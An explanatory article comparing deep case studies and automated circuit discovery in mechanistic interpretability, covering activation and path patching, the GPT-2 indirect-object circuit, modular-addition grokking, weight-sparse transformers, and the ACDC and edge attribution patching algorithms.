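# Detailed Studies of Single Circuits and Broad Automated Coverage in Mechanistic Interpretability

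## What are the two strategies, and what is needed to compare them?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. Much of the work concerns language models, programs that take in text and predict what comes next. A training process adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of them, until its predictions are good. Because nobody writes the rules the model follows, its developers end up with a working system but no description of how it works. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likened recovering that description to turning compiled machine code back into readable source code.

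Mechanistic interpretability researchers use two strategies. A *deep case study* takes a single behaviour, such as the way a model completes one type of sentence, and tries to identify the role of every part involved and test each role by experiment. *Broad automated coverage* uses an algorithm or another language model to produce explanations of many behaviours or internal parts, with little human attention to each. Judging either kind of explanation requires some knowledge of how the model works internally.

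### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model continues with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use this as their teaching example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" alone, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*.) It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives:

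state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum at each token's position is called the *residual stream*. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no computing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds a result to it.

The attention output comes from several *attention heads* working in parallel. A head can move information from one token's position to a later one, but not to an earlier one. The *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron) contains the neurons and processes each position separately, so only heads can carry information about the Colosseum to the word "in", where the model makes its prediction. At the end, the model converts the state at that position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and "Rome" should score highest.

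### Features and circuits

A *feature* is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a recognisable property of the input or output. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". For "Colosseum", one might look for directions that represent "ancient building" or "in Italy".

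A single neuron often responds to more than one feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, reviewed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024). It holds that a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons. This is possible because a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features occur at once. If the hypothesis is right, going through a model's neurons one by one can't produce a list of its features.

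A *circuit* is the subset of a model's parts and connections responsible for one behaviour. Olah and colleagues defined it as a set of features and the weights that join them. According to Rai and colleagues, researchers working on language models later used whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units. Both definitions are still in use, so a count of a circuit's parts means little without the units. A circuit of ten heads is very different in size from one of ten features.

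### Patching and ablation

Suppose a researcher wants the circuit that leads from "Colosseum" to "Rome". *Activation patching* replaces one part's output with its output on another input and measures the effect on the answer. In the version that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on a similar prompt with a different answer, "The Louvre is in", and save the output of the internal parts.
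2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one part with the value saved from the Louvre run.
3. Check how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
4. Repeat for the other parts.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", that part carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Patching doesn't reveal parts that respond only to the sentence being English, or to its being about a location, because both prompts share those properties. The choice of the other prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, patching locates the parts that respond to the language. If both prompts name the Colosseum, but one ends in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", patching locates the parts that determine which fact about the building the model retrieves.

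The direction of the patch also matters. Putting Louvre values into the Colosseum run tests whether a part is necessary to keep the answer "Rome", while putting Colosseum values into the Louvre run tests whether a part is sufficient to produce that answer. If two heads both carry the landmark's identity to the last word and either is enough on its own, overwriting just one of them in the Colosseum run changes nothing, because the other still works. A researcher who ran only that test would conclude that neither head mattered, but the sufficiency test detects both. If the model needs the two heads together, the necessity test detects both and the sufficiency test detects neither.

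*Ablation* removes a part's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input. The last option is the same operation as patching. Zero is a crude choice because it isn't necessarily a neutral value inside the network, and the average is somewhat better. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer values from another prompt, partly because these tend to keep the model closer to states it enters in normal use.

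Any form of ablation can understate how much a part does in the intact model. In some circuits, when researchers knock out an important head, a backup head that normally contributes little takes over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

### Scoring a circuit

Once a search has produced a candidate circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and sees how well the model still performs. The result is the circuit's *faithfulness*. A common formula comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopted it for their benchmark of circuit-finding methods:

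f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is performance on the task, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, G is the full model, and ∅ is the "empty" circuit, meaning the model with all components ablated.

As an example with invented numbers, let m be the score of the right city minus the score of a wrong one, averaged over a hundred landmark prompts like the one about the Colosseum. The full model gets 4.0. With every component set to its average output, the model still slightly favours the right answers and gets 0.5. With only the circuit left running, it gets 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the gap between the averaged model and the full one. Without subtracting 0.5, a circuit with no components would score 0.5 / 4.0, or 12.5 per cent.

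The value of f can exceed 1. Some heads work against the right answer, and if the circuit leaves them out, m(C) might rise to 4.7 in the invented case and f to 1.2. Whether that is a good result depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two scores, one that rewards higher performance and another that penalises any departure from the full model in either direction. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead takes the difference between the model's performance and the circuit's, which would be 0.7 here and is ideally 0.

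The score also depends on the type of ablation, and it is an average over prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which performance varied so much between prompts that a circuit could match the model well on average but badly on any single prompt. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 over a hundred landmarks may therefore match the model badly on the Colosseum.

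A high faithfulness score also does not show that the intact model relies on the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a paper on circuits with backup parts, makes this point and pairs faithfulness with the opposite experiment, which ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. If the model still answers "Rome", other parts can also produce the answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same two tests as faithfulness and completeness.

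Finally, the comparison has to account for circuit size, because the whole model, counted as one circuit, has a faithfulness of exactly 1 but explains nothing. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them.

### Localisation and explanation

Everything so far concerns *localisation*, finding which parts matter for a behaviour, which is separate from *explanation*, stating what those parts compute. Suppose that patching picks out an MLP layer at the position of "Colosseum". That layer might retrieve the city, retrieve the country from which a later layer gets the capital, or strengthen a signal from an earlier layer. All of these could give the same patching result. To tell them apart, somebody has to form hypotheses, devise prompts for which they predict different results, and run the model on those prompts.

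Researchers automated localisation first. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided the usual method into three steps. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decides how finely to divide the network, and then patches repeatedly until the unnecessary connections are gone. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. On one task in GPT-2 small, a small language model from 2019, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. The researcher still had to work out what the remaining parts did, and Conmy and colleagues left automating that step to future work. Two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still described such tools as finding the relevant subgraph without describing the roles of its components.

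By then, researchers had automated a different kind of description, short labels for single neurons or features. A language model wrote each label from the text passages that most activated the neuron or feature, and researchers scored the label by how well it predicted activity on other passages. A label like "mentions of Roman monuments" describes when a neuron or feature is active, but not what the rest of the network does with that activity, so it does not explain how the model gets to "Rome".

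### Depth and breadth

*Depth* is how much of the computation behind one behaviour an account explains, and how precisely. *Breadth* is how many inputs, behaviours or parts of the network have any account. Sharkey and colleagues draw similar distinctions when they say the field can progress by making descriptions more causal, by covering more of the network, and by covering a wider range of tasks.

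Both measures combine properties that can vary independently. An account can be precise but cover only a small share of the computation. Marks and colleagues examined one circuit by hand, for making a verb agree with its subject across an intervening clause, and could give a readable explanation of how the model finds the subject's number and carries it to the verb. But they had cut the circuit to 86 nodes to keep the labelling manageable, and its faithfulness was 0.21. Breadth can likewise mean covering components or covering behaviours. Labelling every neuron covers all the neurons but doesn't explain any behaviour from start to finish, and a circuit for every landmark prompt would leave most of the model's behaviours unexplained.

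### Why researchers have to choose

Researchers don't have time to study every behaviour in depth. Olah and colleagues wrote of "thousands of hours" spent on individual neurons, and added that they had only begun to understand a single vision model. Conmy and colleagues called the amount of manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models and more behaviours. Most of the work is guessing what a part of the model does, testing the guess and revising it. Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely show this process, only the final description, so it is hard to tell from published papers how much work a case study took.

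How serious this is depends on whether findings carry over. Rai and colleagues write that if similar circuits form in different models, work on small models will inform the study of large ones, and if not, each model and task will need its own investigation. The next case studies will also probably take more effort than the finished ones, because researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, a habit Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability". Attempts on arbitrary behaviours have been less successful.

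The two strategies date from the start of the field. In 2020 Olah and colleagues promised both "deep dives" into single features of InceptionV1 and "broad overviews" of all the features they understood. Work on language models before 2022 mostly concerned particular features or neurons (Yao and Prakash, *Circuit Discovery*, 2024). Complete circuits began to appear in 2022, including the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues reported GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name to end a sentence. Automated localisation followed in 2023, along with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. By 2024 Marks and colleagues had used such dictionaries to find circuits for thousands of behaviours without human supervision. Attribution graphs, which map how features influenced one another on a single prompt, came to prominence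 in 2025. In 2026 researchers were assessing interpretability agents, language-model systems meant to automate the explaining as well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) illustrates one difficulty with an answer from GPT-5 about the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. The answer gives heads and their roles and cites the published literature for them, but credits the discovery to the wrong laboratory.

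## How is one behaviour analysed in depth, and how complete have the accounts become?

The best-known deep case study of a language model is about how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually ranks "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", above "John", as a fluent reader would. Wang and colleagues tried to work out how the model, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, does this from start to finish.

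### The task and its measure

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with first names from a list of 100 and with places and objects from a list of 20. Every prompt names the giver twice and the receiver once. They picked the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

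The researchers measured the model's performance by the *logit difference*, which is the score it gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and scored the right name higher on 99.3 per cent of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e to the power 3.56).

The logit difference compares only the two names. The right name gets an average probability of only 49 per cent, so the model often gives other words considerable weight. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 per cent of prompts right. An account built on the logit difference therefore explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it produces a name at all.

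### Path patching

Activation patching is too blunt to show which part feeds which. If a researcher overwrites a head in layer 3, everything in the later layers recomputes, and the change in the answer mixes the head's own contribution with whatever it set off further on. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to isolate a single route. It changes what one part (the sender) passes to another (the receiver) while the other heads stay fixed:

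1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". Save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the copy. Hold all other heads at their original values, but let the MLP layers recompute.
3. Save the value that the receiver would have had in that run.
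4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver with the saved value, and let everything after it run normally. Record how far the logit difference falls.

No name repeats in the copy, so it has no right answer. If a route carries information that the model needs to pick "Mary", patching it from the copy should lower the logit difference. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalised the technique into a formal way of stating which routes through a network matter.

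The receiver can be the model's final output or the *query*, *key* or *value* input of a later attention head. The head forms a query at the position where it will write and a key at each position it could read from, and the match between query and key sets how much attention each position gets. The value is the information the head carries over from the positions it attends to. Path patching can therefore test whether an early head affects which positions a later head attends to or what information it carries over from them.

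### From the output back to the first "John"

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. With the final scores as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). These heads attend strongly from the last word to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59.

Where a head attends doesn't show how it affects the output, so the researchers tested separately whether the heads copied the names they attended to. They gave each head the model's internal state at a name, as if it were attending to that name alone, and checked which words its output favoured. For the three heads, the name was among the top five words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers called these three *name mover heads*.

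The name mover heads copy whatever name they attend to, so whether they output Mary or John depends on their attention. Wang and colleagues therefore took the name movers' query as the next receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence it. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads attend mainly to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues call them *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject, John.

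An S-inhibition head might pass on the name to avoid, or the position to avoid. To separate these, the researchers wrote prompts that kept one signal intact while scrambling or reversing the other, and patched the four heads' outputs from them. A random name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position while keeping the name took it to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". A simple sum fits the six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7 per cent of the baseline:

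logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

The position signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed. The name signal is 1 when intact, 0 when random and −1 when reversed. Most of the information reaching the name movers therefore indicates a position in the sentence.

The pointer comes from heads that act at the second "John". Some of them, the *duplicate token heads*, attend straight back to the first "John". Others, the *induction heads*, attend to the next word, "went", where a *previous token head* has already recorded that "John" came just before. Both routes carry the position of the first "John". When the researchers patched these heads from prompts with altered positions, they reproduced at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position reproduced less than 8 per cent of it.

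The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
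| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Supply the name when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as 1.1 per cent of the model's pairs of head and token position, but it includes 26 of the 144 heads, or 18 per cent.

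Some heads also play the same roles outside the task. On random tokens repeated once, heads 2.2 and 4.11 scored highest for attending to the previous token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern. Head 0.10 didn't behave as a duplicate token head on that test. The researchers say they lacked time for some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads, including one on whether these heads copy position information.

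### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name prompts. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it kept 87 per cent of the performance. They took each average over prompts built from the same template, so the circuit did not have to compute some information about the sentence's grammar, such as that a name belongs at the end, because the replaced heads still supplied it.

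A cruder circuit of 13 heads was more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the full model. It left out the backup and negative heads and kept only the clearest members of the other classes. Faithfulness alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the 26-head circuit.

Their *completeness* test asks whether the circuit and the model respond alike when someone removes the same heads from both. For a set of heads K inside the circuit C of the model M, with F as the average logit difference, the score is

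incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and it should be small for every K. The cruder circuit fails when K is the three name movers, because the full model has backups for them and the cruder circuit has none. The 26-head circuit passed when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. It failed when the researchers built K one head at a time, each time adding the head that made the mismatch worst. The largest gap was 3.09, against a full-model score of 3.56, and the cruder circuit did about as badly. The sets that caused these failures mix heads from several classes (one was 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2), and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what they have in common.

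The *minimality* test checks whether every head in the circuit contributes. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make its contribution visible. Without the other three S-inhibition heads, the circuit scores 1.01, and also removing 8.10 lowers the score to 0.24, a drop equal to 22 per cent of the full model's score. The weakest heads barely pass. Removing backup head 9.0 lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1 per cent of the full model's score, which was the minimum required.

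The completeness failure is the most informative of these results, I would say, if the aim is to predict the model under unusual conditions.

Researchers can no longer use the description of the seven classes of attention heads to predict what GPT-2 small will do once five well-chosen heads are removed, even though the description seems complete.

### What the account leaves out

All 26 parts are attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on heads rather than MLP layers because, they argued, only heads move information between words. But removing the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference, so that the model favours "John". Removing any single later MLP layer has little effect, though removing all the later ones together brings the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues do not explain what the MLP layers contribute or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second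 "John".

The account also covers only the 15 templates. The researchers used the circuit to design prompts that should confuse the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. To test this, the researchers put a short sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two halves of the story. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the ordinary prompts. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the errors.

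The prediction succeeded, though it is modest, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis doesn't cover. Later studies have tested the circuit on other kinds of prompt.

### Backup heads and negative heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they removed all three known ones at once and expected the behaviour to collapse. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, and other heads that had contributed little before were now writing the name. They kept the eight with the largest effect above a 2 per cent threshold, which they describe as arbitrary. Four of them behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one follows the subject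 of the clause.

Researchers now call this compensation *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues guessed, but did not test, that it comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them.

The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, read the correct name and lower its score. Without them the circuit scores 4.07, higher than the whole model. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the penalty in training when the model is confidently wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) connected them to self-repair. They lower the score of a name that earlier layers already favour, so when the name movers are removed and the name is less favoured, they lower its score less. On this task the two heads account for 39 per cent of the self-repair. The backup heads work by a different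 mechanism.

Both findings hold beyond the 15 templates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed individual attention heads in several models on ordinary text and found self-repair in many of the later layers. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head.

Removing parts one at a time will therefore miss some of the parts of a circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the three name movers, first by the effect of removing each head from the intact model and then by how much that effect grew once the name movers were gone. Each ranking was scored by the chance that it places a true backup head above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is guessing. The first ranking scored 0.60 and the second 0.94, but the second method requires knowing which heads to remove first.

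### A network explained almost entirely

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a much smaller network and left far less unexplained. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 and 20 sum to 120, so the answer is 7.

The network does this by turning numbers into angles. It places each number from 0 to 112 on a circle, adds the angles of the two inputs, and finds the answer whose angle matches the total. It uses five circles at once, each with its own step size. On the circle with frequency 14, each step of one is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. The sum of 100 and 20 then goes as follows:

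1. The number 100 lands at 140.2 degrees, after whole turns drop out, and 20 lands at 172.0 degrees. The embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, holds their cosines and sines: −0.77 and 0.64 for 100, and −0.99 and 0.14 for 20.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these using the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. That gives (−0.77)(−0.99) − (0.64)(0.14) = 0.67. The matching rule for sines gives −0.74. The two values belong to an angle of 312.2 degrees.
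3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute the cosine of the gap between 312.2 degrees and the angle of c. The number 7 sits at 312.2 degrees, so the gap is zero and it gets the maximum, 1.

One circle isn't enough to clearly separate the correct answer, 7, from the other numbers. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 15 is only 3.2 degrees away from 7 and scores 0.998. On the circle with frequency 35, the two are nearly opposite, and 15 scores −0.99. The network adds up the results from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, 7 gets a total of 5 and 15 gets about 1.4.

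The evidence for this is unusually strong. The weights from the MLP neurons to the output scores reduce to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55 per cent of the total size. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores across all pairs of inputs. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

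The ablation results support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly worsened performance, while removing everything except the five cut the error by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was noise. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers.

This account still has gaps, but they are small compared with those in the GPT-2 account. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely fit a simple formula in a single frequency, and the other 79 fit less well. The embedding also contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the model hardly use.

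Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues explain *grokking*, in which a network like this one memorises its training examples early but fails on new ones, then suddenly gets nearly all the new ones right after about 10,000 passes through the data. By tracking how much the network relied on its five frequencies, the researchers found that the general method had been forming since about pass 1,400, although test scores showed only the later jump. The jump came when weight decay (a training pressure towards smaller weights) removed what the network had memorised.

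Several features of the setting made this possible. The researchers could check every possible input, since there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769. The network performs one task with one circuit, whereas each part of GPT-2 small is also used to process other English text. The researchers left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the arithmetic in most transformers. Modular addition also has a mathematical structure that a trained person can recognise in the weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on the study, describes Fourier transforms, the mathematics behind the circles, as elegant but specific to this task.

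The account also depends on the kind of network. Nanda and colleagues got broadly consistent results with other depths and prime numbers, but *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks without attention can use algorithms that don't rely on these trigonometric rules. Even in this favourable case, the analysis took a lot of manual effort, and Nanda and colleagues think larger models will need automated methods.

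### Models trained to be simple

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to give models that handle real text some of the toy network's simple structure. In an ordinary model, nearly every neuron connects to all of its layer's inputs, which allows superposition. The researchers trained models in which most of these connections don't exist.

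After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. All the weights can be nonzero at the start, and the permitted number shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also limited activations, so that about a quarter of the values at each point in the network can be nonzero. The models were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models, part of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

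To compare circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform the task to a fixed standard. These parts were single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single reads from and writes to the residual stream, all far finer than attention heads. At any given standard, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

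The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections, so it is small enough to describe completely. In the models' vocabulary, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form a single token, such as (" or ('.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active on either token. Gao and colleagues call it a quote detector.
2. Another neuron in the same layer is positive for the double quotation mark and negative for the single one, so its sign records the type.
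3. In a later layer, one attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is practically constant, so at the end of the string it looks back for an opening quotation mark, whatever the string contains.
4. The head copies the type to the last position, where a positive value favours the double mark and a negative value the single one.

The two neurons and the two channels of the head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers found that some of the parts mean the same thing across all the training text and others don't.

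### A stricter ablation test

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside their circuit with averages over sentences that had the same structure. Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside theirs with averages over all the training text. Those averages contain nothing specific to the task, so the circuit itself must compute any information it needs about the format. Gao and colleagues also removed the circuit and left the rest of the model in place, and performance collapsed.

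This is an improvement, but the researchers acknowledge that it is less demanding than causal scrubbing, which swaps in varied real activations instead of averages. The pruning procedure also rescales the circuit's final scores before measuring them, and Gao and colleagues say they don't know whether this is justified in general.

Their best evidence comes from a different circuit, which decides how many square brackets to close at the end of a list. They found that the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, instead of counting them. Longer text dilutes the average, so the researchers predicted that the model would mistake a nested list for a flat one if the list was long enough, and it did. They could also cause the opposite error by placing an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding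 the circuit led the researchers to a failure they had no other reason to look for, which was not quite true of the confusing sentences about Mary and John.

The published bracket circuit has 7 parts and 4 connections, but the researchers reached it by hand. They removed 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed redundant, then rescaled two values to compensate. They analysed three of the 20 tasks this way, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For the third, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string, they describe what they believe is the algorithm and call the circuit partly interpretable.

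In the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares these results with the study of GPT-2. He points out that the older circuit has more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each and leaves the MLP layers unexplained, while the new ones explain behaviours "of roughly similar complexity" with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The size comparison is fair, but the string circuit's task is simpler than finding an indirect object because it only requires looking up a single earlier token. Tracking a variable is closer in complexity, but the variable-tracking circuit is the least well understood of the three.

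### The cost, and the objection that these are new models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and can't take much advantage of scattered zeros. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

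The main objection is that Gao and colleagues trained a new model to be explained, whereas Wang and colleagues explained an existing one. A readable circuit for closing strings in the new model doesn't show how any ordinary model closes them. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder, and in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* he calls the need to train new models a downside that his team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

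The researchers suggest that the method could be tied to existing models. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model and connected them at every layer with *bridges*, which translate between the two models' internal states. Training favoured keeping the predictions much the same when a run started in one model, crossed a bridge and finished in the other. If this works, a bridge can convert a change to one readable part of the sparse model into a matching change in the ordinary one.

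Two experiments tested this. Altering the part that records the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. Altering a part that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also had the expected effect, but it was weaker. These early results, from a very small model, show that the two models share some information in a form the bridge can carry, but not that both use the same circuit.

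For large models, the authors suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of important situations, such as deception or refusal. In a comment on Gao's forum post announcing the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The authors acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

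The accuracy of the small circuits is also in dispute, even for the sparse models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match what the model computes. Such a mismatch is plausible because the search selects for any small set of parts that can do the task, and that set may work differently on its own than it does inside the whole model. If performance collapses when the circuit is removed, that shows the model needs those parts, but not that they play the roles shown in the diagram.

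*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging about the weights. It tested individual weights, including some from one of Gao and colleagues' models, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. It also notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so a weight's role in closing strings may be only one of several.

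## How do algorithms find circuits automatically, and how good are they?

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit backwards from the output by hand, one round of patching at a time. Since 2023, researchers have written programs that automate this search. Most of these programs treat a model as a set of parts joined by *edges*, each carrying the output of one part to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the parts are attention heads and MLP layers (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). The researcher usually supplies pairs of prompts, a clean one ("The Colosseum is in") and a corrupted one ("The Louvre is in"), and the program returns a list of edges.

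### ACDC removes one edge at a time

ACDC, the 2023 algorithm, stays closest to the manual procedure:

1. Start with the whole network and go through its parts from the output back to the input.
2. At each part, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the predictions away from those of the intact model.
4. If the change is below a threshold τ, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
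5. Go on to the next edge.

Let G be the full model, H the network as pruned so far, and D the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of next-word probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. ACDC removes an edge when

D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

ACDC runs the model over the prompts once for each edge it tests, which takes roughly 32,000 runs for GPT-2 small. It judges each removal against the network it has already pruned, so each decision depends on the earlier ones. Conmy and colleagues report that on one task the order in which ACDC visited the edges affected the result.

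### Edge attribution patching estimates every effect at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the thousands of experiments with an estimate. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) scores each edge as

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the answer's score changes as the activation changes, measured on the clean prompt. If the corrupted prompt lowers an activation by 3 units, and the score rises by 2 for every unit, EAP predicts that patching the edge would lower the score by 6. Real activations are vectors, so the program multiplies the change in activation by the gradient entry by entry and adds up the results. For each pair of prompts, EAP needs one forward pass on each prompt to get all the activations. It also needs one backward pass, the calculation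 that training uses to adjust a model's weights, to get all the gradients. The number of passes is the same however many edges the model has.

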